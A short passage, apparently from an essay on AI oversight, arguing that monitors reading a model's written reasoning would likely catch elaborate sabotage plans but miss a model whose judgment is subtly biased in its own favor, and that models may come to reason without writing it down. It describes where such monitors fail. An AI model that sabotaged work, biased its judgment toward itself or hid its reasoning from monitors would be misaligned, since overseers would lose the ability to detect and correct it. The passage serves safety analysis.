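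If they are right, monitors that read a model's reasoning should usually catch a model that plans elaborate sabotage but often miss one whose judgment is slightly biased in its own favor. Nobody has yet measured how many written reasoning steps most dangerous behaviors require, and the number will probably fall as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.
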